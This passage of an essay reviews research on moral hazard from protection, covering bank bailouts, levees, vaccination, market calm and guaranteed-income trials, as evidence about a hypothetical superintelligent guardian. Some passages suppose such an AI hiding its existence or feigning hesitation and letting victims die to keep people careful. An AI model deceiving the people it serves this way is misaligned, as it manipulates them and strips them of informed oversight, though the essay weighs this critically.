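*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 by building there instead of somewhere safer. Floods would do $80,000 of damage to each house, and a levee would cost the government $5 million. If the families expected no levee, they would build elsewhere. But once all 100 houses are standing, a levee would prevent $8 million of damage, so the government builds it. The families gain $2 million in total, and taxpayers lose $5 million. If the government announces that it will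 never build a levee, or refuses to discuss the matter, families who can do this sum will ignore it. They can also look at what the government did after earlier floods, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds.

At each point, the government in this example chooses the best action for the future, taking past decisions as fixed. In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, its mistake is to ignore how the expectation of a levee influenced those decisions. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

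Families also have to guess what their neighbours will do, because the levee is worth its cost only if at least 63 houses need it. A family that expects to be almost alone on the plain stays away. *Time-Consistent Bailout Plans* (Pastén, 2011) finds the same pattern in a model of bank bailouts based on Farhi and Tirole's. Banks that expect no rescue keep enough cash to avoid needing one, while banks that expect a large rescue prepare so badly that the government has to provide it. Reputation helps a patient government keep its word, because breaking it once would lead banks to expect the largest possible rescue from then on. This rules out the worst outcomes in the model, but it does not necessarily make a promise of no rescues believable.

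Goodfriend and Lacker explain why central banks find it harder than ordinary lenders to refuse to lend. A commercial bank that agrees to lend to a firm on demand attaches conditions, such as a limit on the firm's debts, and can withdraw if the firm breaks them. It wants to withdraw from an insolvent firm because it would lose its own money. A central bank usually takes collateral, so any loss falls on the deposit insurer or taxpayers. It is also responsible for the whole financial system, and nobody can easily prove that letting a particular bank fail would have been harmless.

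The record of bank rescues was not very ambiguous by the 1990s. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, cites a study by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31.

### Rescuing some and refusing others

Freixas nevertheless defends ambiguity. He weighs the cost of rescuing a bank, which includes the subsidy that an expected rescue gives to its borrowing, against the social cost of letting it fail. If the central bank can commit beforehand, its best policy for many banks is a mixed strategy, in which it chooses at random which to rescue and which to liquidate. A bank is eligible for this treatment only if it has the right amount of uninsured debt. That usually means a small amount, but it may mean a large amount where uninsured lenders monitor the bank usefully. With commitment,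 the central bank does better under this mixed strategy than by never rescuing any bank. If a bank's failure would do enough damage, however, the central bank should always rescue it, a policy known as "too big to fail".

In this model, chance rather than secrecy restrains the banks. Freixas rejects the common argument that banks would take more risk if the central bank published its policy, because banks with rational expectations would already have taken that policy into account. Without a way to commit, the central bank does whatever is cheaper at the time.

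Goodfriend and Lacker compare a mixed strategy, in which the central bank decides at random whether to lend, to a roulette wheel. If the wheel landed on "do not lend" when the central bank wanted to save a failing bank, it would be tempted to ignore the result. Tax authorities manage to audit people at random, partly because they have learned that evasion grows when they stop. But they audit many people and publish the number, whereas bank rescues are so rare that one can change what every bank expects.

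Vagueness may even make matters worse over time. When a central bank rescues a kind of institution it has never rescued before, similar institutions think they are more likely to be rescued and take more risk, which makes the next rescue more likely. Goodfriend and Lacker therefore expected rescues to spread. Twenty-five years later, Lacker's *From the “Lender of Last Resort” to “Too Big to Fail”* (2024) described how the Federal Reserve's interventions in credit markets had grown significantly in scale and scope over half a century. That fits the prediction, although interventions could also have grown because finance became less stable for other reasons.

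In other models too, a mixture would restrain banks if the central bank could stick to it. In *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, the mixture leads a bank to hold more capital and cash than the rules require, unless these are too expensive. But the temptation to rescue can be strong. In Huang and Goodhart's *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort* (1999), a central bank worried only about contagion rescues too readily, and banks take a lot of risk. Adding a concern about moral hazard makes the central bank only slightly less willing to step in.

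### Waiting to find out how bad things are

A government may have a better reason to hold back if it does not know what kind of crisis it faces. In *Uncertainty as Commitment*, Nosal and Ordoñez (2013) study a government that sees one bank in trouble and cannot tell whether others will follow. A healthy bank can buy the failing one if the problem is isolated, but only the government can help if it is widespread.

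Suppose a rescue costs $10 billion, and letting the first bank fail in a general crisis does $15 billion of damage. Rescuing at once costs $10 billion whether the problem is isolated or general. Waiting costs nothing if the problem is isolated, but $25 billion if it is general, because the first bank's failure does its damage and the government then has to rescue the rest. On average, waiting is cheaper if the chance of a general crisis is below 40%.

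The first bank to get into trouble may therefore receive no help, even though the government will save the others later. No bank wants to be first, so each tries to borrow a little less and hold a little more cash than its rivals. In the basic version of the model, this competition removes all the excess risk, but it removes only part of that risk if luck also affects which bank fails first. This competition is the reverse of Farhi and Tirole's result, in which banks seek safety by failing together.

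The restraint disappears if one bank is much larger than the others. Nobody can afford to buy it, so the government has to save it even if it fails first, and the smaller banks only need to be slightly safer than it is. Better information can also weaken the effect. If the government can tell early that a crisis is general, it has no reason to wait. A superintelligent guardian would probably know at once how far a danger had spread. To restrain people in this way, it would have to pretend to hesitate and let the first victims die.

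### Announcing which disasters qualify

Levy Yeyati and Cordella's argument for promising rescue only after outside shocks is also an argument against ambiguity. In the earlier example, the bank's owners refused to gamble when the government promised to save the bank from half of all recessions, but gambled when it prevented half of all failures, whatever their cause. A government that tossed a coin after every failure would also save the bank half the time whatever the cause, so the owners would gamble. A coin toss is still better than certain rescue, under which the owners lose nothing by gambling.

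The promise works only if the protector can separate bad luck from bad choices, which is not always possible. No single bank is to blame for a recession, but a bank that lends mainly to property developers has chosen to be heavily exposed to one. Goodfriend and Lacker warn that owners will take more risk in the circumstances where they expect help. A good rule would have to account for how far each bank had exposed itself, and some of that information would be private or hard to describe in advance. Even a central bank that is trying to be clear therefore cannot avoid some ambiguity.

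### What investors learned from Lehman Brothers

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, with a guarantee worth about $30 billion. In September the US government let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, partly to show investors that they could not rely on rescue. Markets fell into turmoil, and the government soon rescued the insurer AIG and set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

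Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, used market prices to estimate how strongly investors expected banks to be rescued. A bailout normally protects a bank's lenders but not its shareholders. If investors expect one, bad news about the bank should still lower its share price but have less effect on the cost of insuring its debt against default. If they see a 75% chance of rescue, for example, that cost should react only a quarter as strongly, relative to the share price, as it would if they saw no chance.

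One study covered 31 of the largest US financial institutions from 2004 to 2010. Before the crisis, debt reacted more strongly, relative to shares, at riskier institutions, as it should if lenders expect to bear losses. After the rescue of Bear Stearns, this pattern weakened clearly only among investment banks. After Lehman's failure, it almost disappeared across the financial sector, which suggests that investors had come to think rescue more likely. The pattern persisted among companies outside finance, so general market upheaval doesn't explain the change well.

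After the government refused to rescue Lehman, a decision meant to teach caution, investors became more confident of future rescues. They may have reasoned that the government, having seen what Lehman's failure did, would never allow another, or they may have noticed the rescues that followed. Hett and Schmidt cannot separate these explanations because the rescues came so soon after the failure.

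Investors also seem to have worked out which failures the government would tolerate. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, studied options that pay out when share prices crash. During the crisis, the gap between the price of these options for individual banks and for the whole financial sector grew to four times its earlier level. Kelly and colleagues attribute this largely to a belief that the government would keep the whole sector from collapsing, even if it let single banks fall.

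Berndt and colleagues found that expectations of rescue for the largest banks fell in the following years. The new laws on creditors' losses may be part of the reason, since a government can refuse a rescue more believably when it has a tolerable alternative than when it is merely vague about what it will do.

### Allies and rebels

A promise to defend another country should make an enemy afraid to attack, without making the protected country so confident that it provokes a war.

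American policy on Taiwan is the best-known attempt to use ambiguity both to deter an attacker and to restrain the party being protected. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for the United States to sell the island defensive weapons and maintain the capacity to resist an attack on it, but does not commit American forces to fight. Neither China, which claims Taiwan, nor Taiwan's leaders can be sure whether the United States would intervene. Taiwan's leaders have particular reason for doubt if they bring on a war by declaring independence. Presidents have sometimes spoken more plainly. In December 2003 George W. Bush publicly criticised Taiwan's president for seeming ready to change the status quo unilaterally. In 2021 and 2022 Joe Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and his officials then said that the policy had not changed. The long peace is weak evidence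 that ambiguity works, because China lacked the forces to invade for much of this period.

Suppose China would attack if it put the chance of American intervention below 40%, and Taiwan would declare independence if it put the chance above 60%. Any shared estimate between 40% and 60% would prevent both. But if deterring China took a 70% chance, and Taiwan would declare independence at 50%, no single shared estimate would prevent both. A conditional promise still could, by making intervention almost certain after an unprovoked attack and unlikely after a declaration of independence.

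In *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), the political scientist Brett Benson compared different kinds of alliance promise from 1816 to 2000. Alliances that promised help only if the ally was attacked tended to be associated with less conflict, while those that would also support an ally seeking to change the status quo by force could be associated with more. Countries do not choose their alliances at random, so the promises may not explain the whole difference. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay later showed in a formal model that moral hazard can be useful, because backing from a strong ally makes a country readier to fight, and an aggressor who knows this may leave it alone.

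In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Alan Kuperman argued that the prospect of foreign help encouraged Bosnian Muslim leaders in 1992, and Kosovo Albanian rebels later in the decade, to defy much stronger opponents, who then killed many civilians. Critics reply that such groups had strong reasons to resist anyway, and that outside rescue has been too rare and unreliable to explain most rebellions. Two cases cannot settle the matter. If Kuperman is right, leaving people unsure whether rescue will come is a poor remedy, since those who expect to lose everything may gamble on even a slim chance of it. He recommends instead that outsiders not intervene in ways that help rebels unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate.

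### What vagueness costs

Keeping people unsure whether rescue will come removes much of the reassurance that stops savers from running on a sound bank. It can also discourage useful investment. Vinogradov (2010) shows that bankers and depositors with the same information may still disagree about whether the government would save an insolvent bank, and that this disagreement leaves too little money invested when the economy is risky.

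Sudden changes in belief about rescue are also dangerous. In *Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System*, Cukierman and Izhakian assume that lenders act on the worst case they consider possible. A lender who puts the chance of rescue between 60% and 90% behaves as if it were 60%. If an event like Lehman's failure widens that range to between 20% and 90%, the lender acts on 20% and may stop lending. The model is compatible with Hett and Schmidt's result if the failure frightened lenders at first and the later rescues reassured them.

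Vagueness about rescues can also protect regulators. Enoch (1997), in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations*, notes that it may help them put off dealing with bad banks, and recommends that they disclose their decisions afterwards. But disclosure gives banks more evidence for predicting the next rescue.

### Whether a guardian could keep people guessing

People would learn a guardian's real policy quickly if it rescued them in public. If they began by thinking it equally likely that the guardian always rescues people and that it decides each time by coin toss, then after five rescues in a row they should be about 97% sure that it always does. Belief in a God who acts unpredictably may last longer, because believers disagree about which events were rescues. If a guardian hid completely, people would have no known rescues to learn from.

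To stay openly unpredictable, the guardian would have to let some people die whom it could have saved. In the opening example, saving only half of those in danger causes more deaths than reliably saving nine in ten, unless the reliable protection leads people to expose themselves to the danger at least five times as often. Most measured responses to safety devices are far smaller than that.

Random refusals would be easier to defend for small losses. A guardian could repair some burnt kitchens and not others, much as a tax authority audits only some returns, and do so often enough for people to learn the odds without anyone being ruined. But refusing at random would gain it little, since a guardian that can see who left the stove unattended could charge only the careless cooks for repairs.

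Unlike central banks, a superintelligence might be able to commit itself to occasionally refusing rescue. The major powers would verify the training of Neyman's night watchman, and could check that it would obey a random draw. However, a guardian that can make this commitment could instead commit to a published rule. It could promise to stop every asteroid and unprovoked invasion, and to charge people for dangers they had created, which would encourage care without randomly leaving anyone to die.

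## Long periods of safety with no visible protector

People may become less careful even when they don't know a guardian exists, which weakens the case for hiding it. They judge danger partly by how often things go wrong, and a guardian that secretly prevents disasters makes that happen less often.

The cook from the earlier example gives up $40 of time by staying at the stove, which cuts the chance of a $1,000 fire from 10% to 4%. Suppose a hidden guardian puts out nine in ten fires before anyone notices them. The cook then sees a fire after 1% of absences and 0.4% of evenings spent at the stove. From that record, staying appears to save only $6, so the cook leaves. A cook who knew about the guardian would also leave, but this one believes that unattended stoves are safe.

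People take time to grow careless when nothing goes wrong. A cook who has read the true odds of a fire in a safety leaflet might keep watching the pan for years. Whether hiding the protector keeps people careful therefore depends on how much they trust what they have read about a rare danger over what they have seen.

### Learning the odds from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, each drawing a result from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

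In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Choosing the certain loss is like taking a precaution, and on average it loses slightly fewer points than the gamble. 64% of the students who had read the odds chose it, but only 28% of those who had learned the odds by pressing buttons did.

Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each gamble. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its true odds predicted then gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also influenced students more than earlier ones, and a rare loss is unlikely to be among the most recent draws.

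Other psychologists have objected that small samples explain the whole result, so people may weigh what they see sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that small samples are only part of the explanation. The dispute hardly matters for a hidden guardian, because the guardian makes the sample misleading. The students could have corrected their mistake by pressing the buttons more often, but people under a hidden guardian would grow more confident in the wrong odds the longer they watched.

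### Escapes by luck

Some dangers would still leave traces, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Psychologists call an event a near miss if only chance kept it from ending in disaster.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. The people who knew felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Accurate statistics may therefore not be enough to keep people careful.

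Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Some people in South Carolina evacuated for the first, which struck North Carolina instead, but this false alarm had little influence on what they did when the second approached. According to Design World, a study of two decades of uncrewed NASA missions found that the agency recognised near misses as such when its leaders stressed safety.

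A hidden guardian that kept people careful by letting them see how close they had come to disaster would eventually give itself away. If half of all close calls normally ended in disaster, the chance of ten in a row ending harmlessly would be 1 in 1,024, and somebody would start to wonder why. To stay hidden for long, the guardian would have to stop many dangers before anyone noticed them, which would also remove the warnings that kept people careful.

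### Building on flood plains

After a levee, a bank that keeps a river off the surrounding land, is built, people often move in behind it. The levee stops ordinary floods, so more people and property are in the way when a flood is high enough to overtop it. Researchers call this the levee effect. The geographer Gilbert White described it in the 1940s, according to *Sociohydrology*.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new American levees increased the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with areas that had none. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues used about 70 years of land records to compare protected flood plains with the counties around them. Towns spread faster on the protected land after the levees were built, although regulation seems to have gradually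 reversed this.

It is less clear that levees make people careless about floods. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) examines the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. In the major flood of 2017, 3 people per 100,000 died in a protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in an unprotected one, though the water covered similar shares of both. But the two areas have only about 111,000 and 146,000 inhabitants, so the difference is between roughly three deaths and one or two, which chance could easily explain. The protected areas also suffered less damage in ordinary years.

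People who build behind a levee can see it, so they may be relying on it deliberately. Czech villages that had no such protector offer a better test of whether a long period without floods is enough to make people take more risk. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, during which there were seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. The next generation founded them closer to the river again.

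Fanta and colleagues suggest that people stopped being cautious once those who had seen the flood had died. However, later founders may have remembered the flood and decided that they needed the water. The pattern was also stronger in a control area outside the region with the greatest risk of repeated floods, which is odd if memories of local floods were the main cause.

Americans have detailed flood maps and decades of flood records, yet their caution also fades. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied all federal flood insurance policies, whose price does not change after a flood. The number of policies in a community rose by up to 9% after a flood, then declined until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. One more flood adds little to what the records already show, so homeowners were evidently not relying on the records alone. Some may have forgotten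 the flood, while others had moved in since. If a hidden guardian were preventing floods, even the records would mislead homeowners, because the prevented floods would be missing.

### Forgotten diseases

A successful vaccine makes a disease rare, so people see less evidence that they need the vaccine. Oster's *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* found that a large outbreak of whooping cough in an American county cut the share of unvaccinated children starting school by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points. The outbreak had not changed the children's future risk, so parents seem to have responded to hearing about cases. Schaller, Schulkind and Shapiro's *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* (2017) found that outbreaks also led more parents to have their babies vaccinated on time.

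If parents vaccinate their children in response to cases, years without cases should make them less keen to do so. The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning that the disease no longer spread there continuously. The Pan American Health Organization withdrew that status on 17 November 2026, after more than 12 months of unbroken transmission (Kuzmina, *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status. What now?*, 2026). Measles vaccination among children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–2020 to 92.4% in 2025–2026, according to US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Kindergarten MMR Coverage Fell to 92.4% in 2025-2026* (2026). Communities need about 95% to stop the disease spreading.

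Forgetting the disease is a poor explanation for when vaccination fell. Coverage was still above 95% almost two decades after measles had gone, perhaps because states require vaccination for school, but then fell within six years. KFF's *A Step Back for U.S. Public Health* (2026) attributes the decline to Covid-19, growing scepticism about vaccines and a partisan divide. The absence of measles may have made parents easier to persuade against vaccination, but it did not by itself make them stop vaccinating.

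### Calm markets

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that financial stability leads to instability. After a recession, lenders want borrowers who can repay from their income. A few years with hardly any defaults make this caution look unnecessary, so they also lend to borrowers who can pay the interest but have to keep renewing the loan. Eventually they lend to people who can repay only if the assets they bought keep rising in price. By then, even a small fall in prices can cause many defaults.

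Ordinary risk management can have the same effect even when no one feels overconfident. Suppose a bank limits its likely loss in a bad month to $10 million. If its investments typically lose 5% in a bad month, it can hold $200 million of them. After a quiet period in which they lose only 2.5% in a bad month, it can hold $400 million. If it does, and 5% losses return, it loses $20 million in a bad month, twice its limit.

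*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tested Minsky's idea on 60 countries and 259 banking crises, with share prices going back to 1800 in the United States and Britain. It measured volatility, the size of the swings in share prices, and compared it with each country's trend up to that point. A long spell of volatility below the trend predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. After such spells, lending grew and financial firms borrowed more relative to their capital.

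The effect was about 60% stronger for five years of calm than for one, but somewhat weaker for ten years than for five. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people eventually see calm as normal and stop adding risk. Their method cannot show how people would behave if calm were permanent, because the trend falls after decades of calm.

Markets may also be calm for reasons that lead to crises anyway. Cheap credit can steady share prices for a while but leave borrowers with too much debt. Or investors may be calm because they expect the central bank to rescue them, in which case the protector is visible.

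### Hidden and known guardians compared

The opening example assumed that people would not change their behaviour under a hidden guardian. On that assumption, a danger that would otherwise kill 1,000 people a year killed 100 under a hidden guardian and 200 under a known one. If years of safety also led people with a hidden guardian to double their exposure, hiding the guardian would save no lives, because 200 people would die each year either way.

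Hiding the protector would still prevent deliberate reliance on rescue, because people cannot count on a protector they have never heard of. American banks, by contrast, took more risk once the government had approved them for bailout money, even if they never received any. A hidden guardian would change behaviour only as the quiet years accumulated, whereas a known one could change it on the day it was announced. Hiding therefore looks most useful for dangers that nobody has experienced, such as an engineered pandemic, because people have to judge these from descriptions, and in experiments people who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. Gallagher's findings on homeowners, however, suggest that published odds may not keep people cautious for long.

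Complacency does little harm while the guardian works, since the world really is as safe as it looks, but it becomes dangerous if the guardian fails. Suppose the guardian stops for a year after people have doubled their exposure, and 2,000 die. If people had known about the guardian, they might have kept emergency shelters that halved the deaths. If they believed that the hazard naturally killed only 200 a year, they would have had much less reason to pay for shelters, and they would not know why deaths had risen tenfold.

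Knowing about a protector doesn't guarantee that people will prepare. Ferdous and colleagues cite research on a Californian river delta where residents behind a levee ignored or greatly underestimated the remaining flood risk. But a known protector could publish a report on each disaster it had prevented, including how many people would have died. Tinsley and colleagues' results suggest that such reports would encourage precautions if people saw the events as disasters that almost happened, though readers might instead take the reports as proof that the protector never fails.

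## Work and enterprise under guaranteed income

People who know that someone will always feed and house them may stop working, a particular risk under a guardian like Goertzel's AI nanny. Researchers have tested a modest version of such help by paying people a regular income and measuring how much less they work.

### Two reasons to work less

Suppose a woman who earns $20 an hour begins to receive $1,000 a month. If she keeps the whole payment regardless of her earnings, an hour off still costs her $20, but she can more easily afford it, so she may work less. Economists call this an income effect. If the payment instead shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar she earns, an hour off costs her only $10. That gives her another reason to work less, called a substitution effect.

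A guardian that helped people unconditionally would cause only the income effect. One that topped everyone up to a fixed level, like the AI in Yudkowsky's $1,000,000 example, would also cause a very strong substitution effect. Trials of benefits that shrink as people earn more therefore probably overstate how much an equally generous, unconditional guardian would discourage work.

### The American experiments of 1968 to 1982

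Four American experiments tested a negative income tax, which pays a family a guaranteed amount if it earns nothing and less as its earnings rise. If the guarantee were $10,000 and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family that earned $8,000 would receive $6,000, and one that earned $20,000 would receive nothing. About 8,700 families took part, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. The guarantees ranged from 50% to 135% of the poverty line, and most lasted three years.

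Burtless averaged the results in *The Work Response*. Compared with people who were not offered the payments, husbands worked 7% less, and wives and single mothers 17% less. The reductions in weekly hours were more alike, at about 2.3 for husbands, 1.8 for wives and 2.6 for single mothers, because the women had worked less to begin with. In the two later experiments, most of the reduction came from people spending longer without a job rather than working shorter weeks.

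In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more than similar families outside the experiment, but reported earning nearly $1,800 less. They lost about 67 cents of earnings for each extra dollar they received, and ended up only about $900 a year better off.

Some of this loss reflected underreporting, because families that hid earnings received larger payments. When researchers checked the families' reports against unemployment insurance records, the fall in earnings disappeared in Gary. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared, but the figures for husbands and single mothers changed little.

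Burtless also collected estimates that separate the two effects. For husbands, a 10% rise in income with no change in the take-home wage reduced work by about 1%. A 10% cut in the take-home wage, with income held steady, reduced work by slightly less. If that relationship holds for larger changes, a 50% withdrawal rate would by itself reduce husbands' work by about 4%, more than half of the total fall. An unconditional payment would avoid that 4% reduction.

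However, the experiments may have understated the total effect. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) reanalysed the data on two-parent families, along with newly digitised records from a similar experiment in Manitoba, Canada. It found that earlier work on New Jersey had left out about half the households. With the missing data restored, women in New Jersey and Manitoba were 17 to 26% less likely to work, and their hours fell by about a third. Men worked 6 to 10% less in Denver, Manitoba and Pennsylvania. In Manitoba, families on the payments were happier and more satisfied with their marriages.

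Riddell and Riddell also found that the groups in Gary and Seattle differed from the start, so random assignment had probably failed there. This weakens Burtless's averages, which rely heavily on the combined Seattle and Denver results, and makes the 67-cent figure less reliable.

### Payments that people keep when they work

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month. The money replaced unemployment benefits of about the same size, so people were no better off while out of work. But they could keep the basic income if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one. For someone who took a job paying €2,000 a month, the share of the wage lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell from about 66% to 43% (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, *Removing Welfare Traps*, 2021).

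In the first year, people on the basic income worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The true effect could plausibly have been from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. In the second year, they worked 6.6 days more than the control group, but that figure is hard to interpret because a reform of unemployment benefits affected the two groups differently.

Removing the duty to look for work did not make these people passive, and many continued to use employment services. Verho and colleagues think they kept using them mainly because people who joined training and similar programmes received extra money. They also suggest that many of the unemployed lacked the skills to benefit from the better rewards for work. Since the trial did not raise anyone's income while they were out of work, it provides little evidence about the income effect.

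An American trial by the research organisation OpenResearch is much more informative about that. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report it in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026). They randomly chose 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, while another 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had an average household income of about $29,900. The larger payment raised that income by 40% and did not shrink if recipients earned more.

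The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group's average of 30, and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each extra dollar of payments, recipients earned about 16 cents less and whole households about 28 cents less, though the families also gained free time.

The recipients spent much of that time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or training, and those with jobs did not have better ones than people in the control group. The effect on work grew over the trial but may have shrunk towards the end, when recipients took more steps to find a job. They reported being happier in the first year but not in the second.

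In a German trial, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 (DIW Berlin, *Basic Income Pilot Project*). The study concentrated on working people aged 21 to 40 with take-home incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month (Frankfurt School, 2025). *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients did not leave work or significantly reduce their hours, and that their mental health improved. They still averaged 40 hours a week, according to FRIBIS, a basic income research institute.

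But the German trial's results come from only 107 recipients, as WU Vienna's *Empirical Research* (2025) notes. If weekly hours typically differ from the average by about ten, an estimate from a group this small is uncertain by about two hours in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a reduction as large as the American one.

Small samples also help explain why two reviews in 2026 reached different conclusions. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) compared 30 randomised American trials. On average, the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials that paid at least 500 people each, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and the average trial lost track of 37% of its participants.

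By contrast, Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 trials that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income, and its evidence includes studies without random assignment and participants' own accounts. Such evidence can mislead, because some people who are out of work when a trial begins would have found a job anyway. In the OpenResearch trial, official records showed a larger fall in employment than surveys did, and almost all the smaller trials used only surveys. The larger trials are more convincing, although one of the biggest, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its participants.

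### A twelve-year promise in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly made a much longer commitment in Kenya. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for basic food and a little more. Adults in 80 villages received the same payments for only two years, those in 71 received about $500 in a single payment, and those in the other 100 received nothing.

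After almost two years, people promised 12 years of payments worked as many hours in total as people in villages without payments. They did less farm work for wages and spent more time on their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by about 25%, and their income after costs nearly doubled. People were less depressed but also felt less in control of their lives.

Expecting future payments may have led people to start businesses. By then, people promised 12 years of payments had received about as much as those promised two. A typical village without payments had 73 businesses. Villages with the 12-year promise had about ten more than that, and villages with the two-year promise had about three more. The difference could be chance (p = 0.12), but if it is real, people started businesses partly because they knew more money was coming, an effect that a secret guarantee could not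 have.

It is less clear that security encouraged people to start businesses. Villages that received all the money at once gained about 15 businesses each, even though people there had no further payments to fall back on. Having enough money to invest may have mattered more than being safe from failure. A long series of payments could also make investment possible, since people can save up for something expensive.

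### Lottery winners and a common scale

Lottery prizes can be large enough to pay for a lifetime without work. Golosov and colleagues found in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024) that American winners earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Cesarini and colleagues found a smaller effect in Sweden in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). It was equivalent to losing 17 cents of lifetime earnings per dollar for a winner aged 20 and 4 cents for one aged 60.

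These figures depend on assumptions about how winners spread a prize over the years. Lottery players may also differ from other people. Vivalt and colleagues note that players tend to have higher incomes than the people a guaranteed income would target. Both their trial and the American lottery study found that richer people cut back more.

| Study | Change in work | Earnings lost per dollar received |
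|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax (Burtless) | Husbands 2.3 hours a week less, wives 1.8, single mothers 2.6 | About 67 cents for two-parent families in Seattle and Denver, partly because of hidden earnings |
| Finland, first year (Verho and colleagues) | About 0.2 hours a week more, possibly chance | Does not apply, as income out of work did not rise |
| OpenResearch (Vivalt and colleagues) | 1.3 hours a week less, or 2.5 with a partner's hours | 16 cents, or 28 cents for the household |
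| Germany (Bohmann and colleagues) | No significant change | No estimate |
| Kenya, 12-year promise (Banerjee and colleagues) | No fall in total hours | No loss found |
| American lottery winners | Not measured in hours | About 50 cents |
| Swedish lottery winners | Not measured in hours | 4 to 17 cents, depending on age |

The payments usually made people work a little less, but few stopped altogether. If earnings fell by 16 cents for each dollar received, someone earning $32,000 a year would stop working only after receiving $200,000 a year. If they fell by 50 cents, $64,000 would be enough. These figures assume that earnings fall at the same rate however large the payment, which the monthly trials did not test. A guardian that provided everything people now buy would also remove the main reason to earn money.

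### Help that depends on not working

Unemployment insurance pays people only while they are out of work, so it gives them both the means and a reason to delay taking a job. In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month lengthened the average spell without work from 7.8 months to 8.6 months. Vivalt and colleagues note that this effect is small compared with the effects of extending unemployment benefits. One likely reason is that the trial's payments continued when a recipient found a job.

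Disability insurance can have a much larger effect. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, used the fact that some of the American officials who assess claims are stricter than others. For about 23% of applicants, the decision could depend on which official they got. Receiving benefits made these people 28 percentage points less likely to work. The effect was about 50 points for those with the mildest impairments and close to zero for those with the most severe.

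The fall of 28 points is almost seven times the fall in employment in the OpenResearch trial, but the comparison is rough. People on disability insurance are in worse health, their benefits can last for decades, and they can lose those benefits by earning too much. A guardian that helped only people who could not look after themselves might similarly discourage them from trying to.

### Safety nets and new firms

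Protection can also make people more enterprising. Suppose a man can keep a job that pays $40,000 a year or start a business that is equally likely to earn him $100,000 or nothing. The business would earn $50,000 on average, but he may turn it down because he could not live for a year on nothing. If a safety net guarantees him $20,000, he can afford to start the business.

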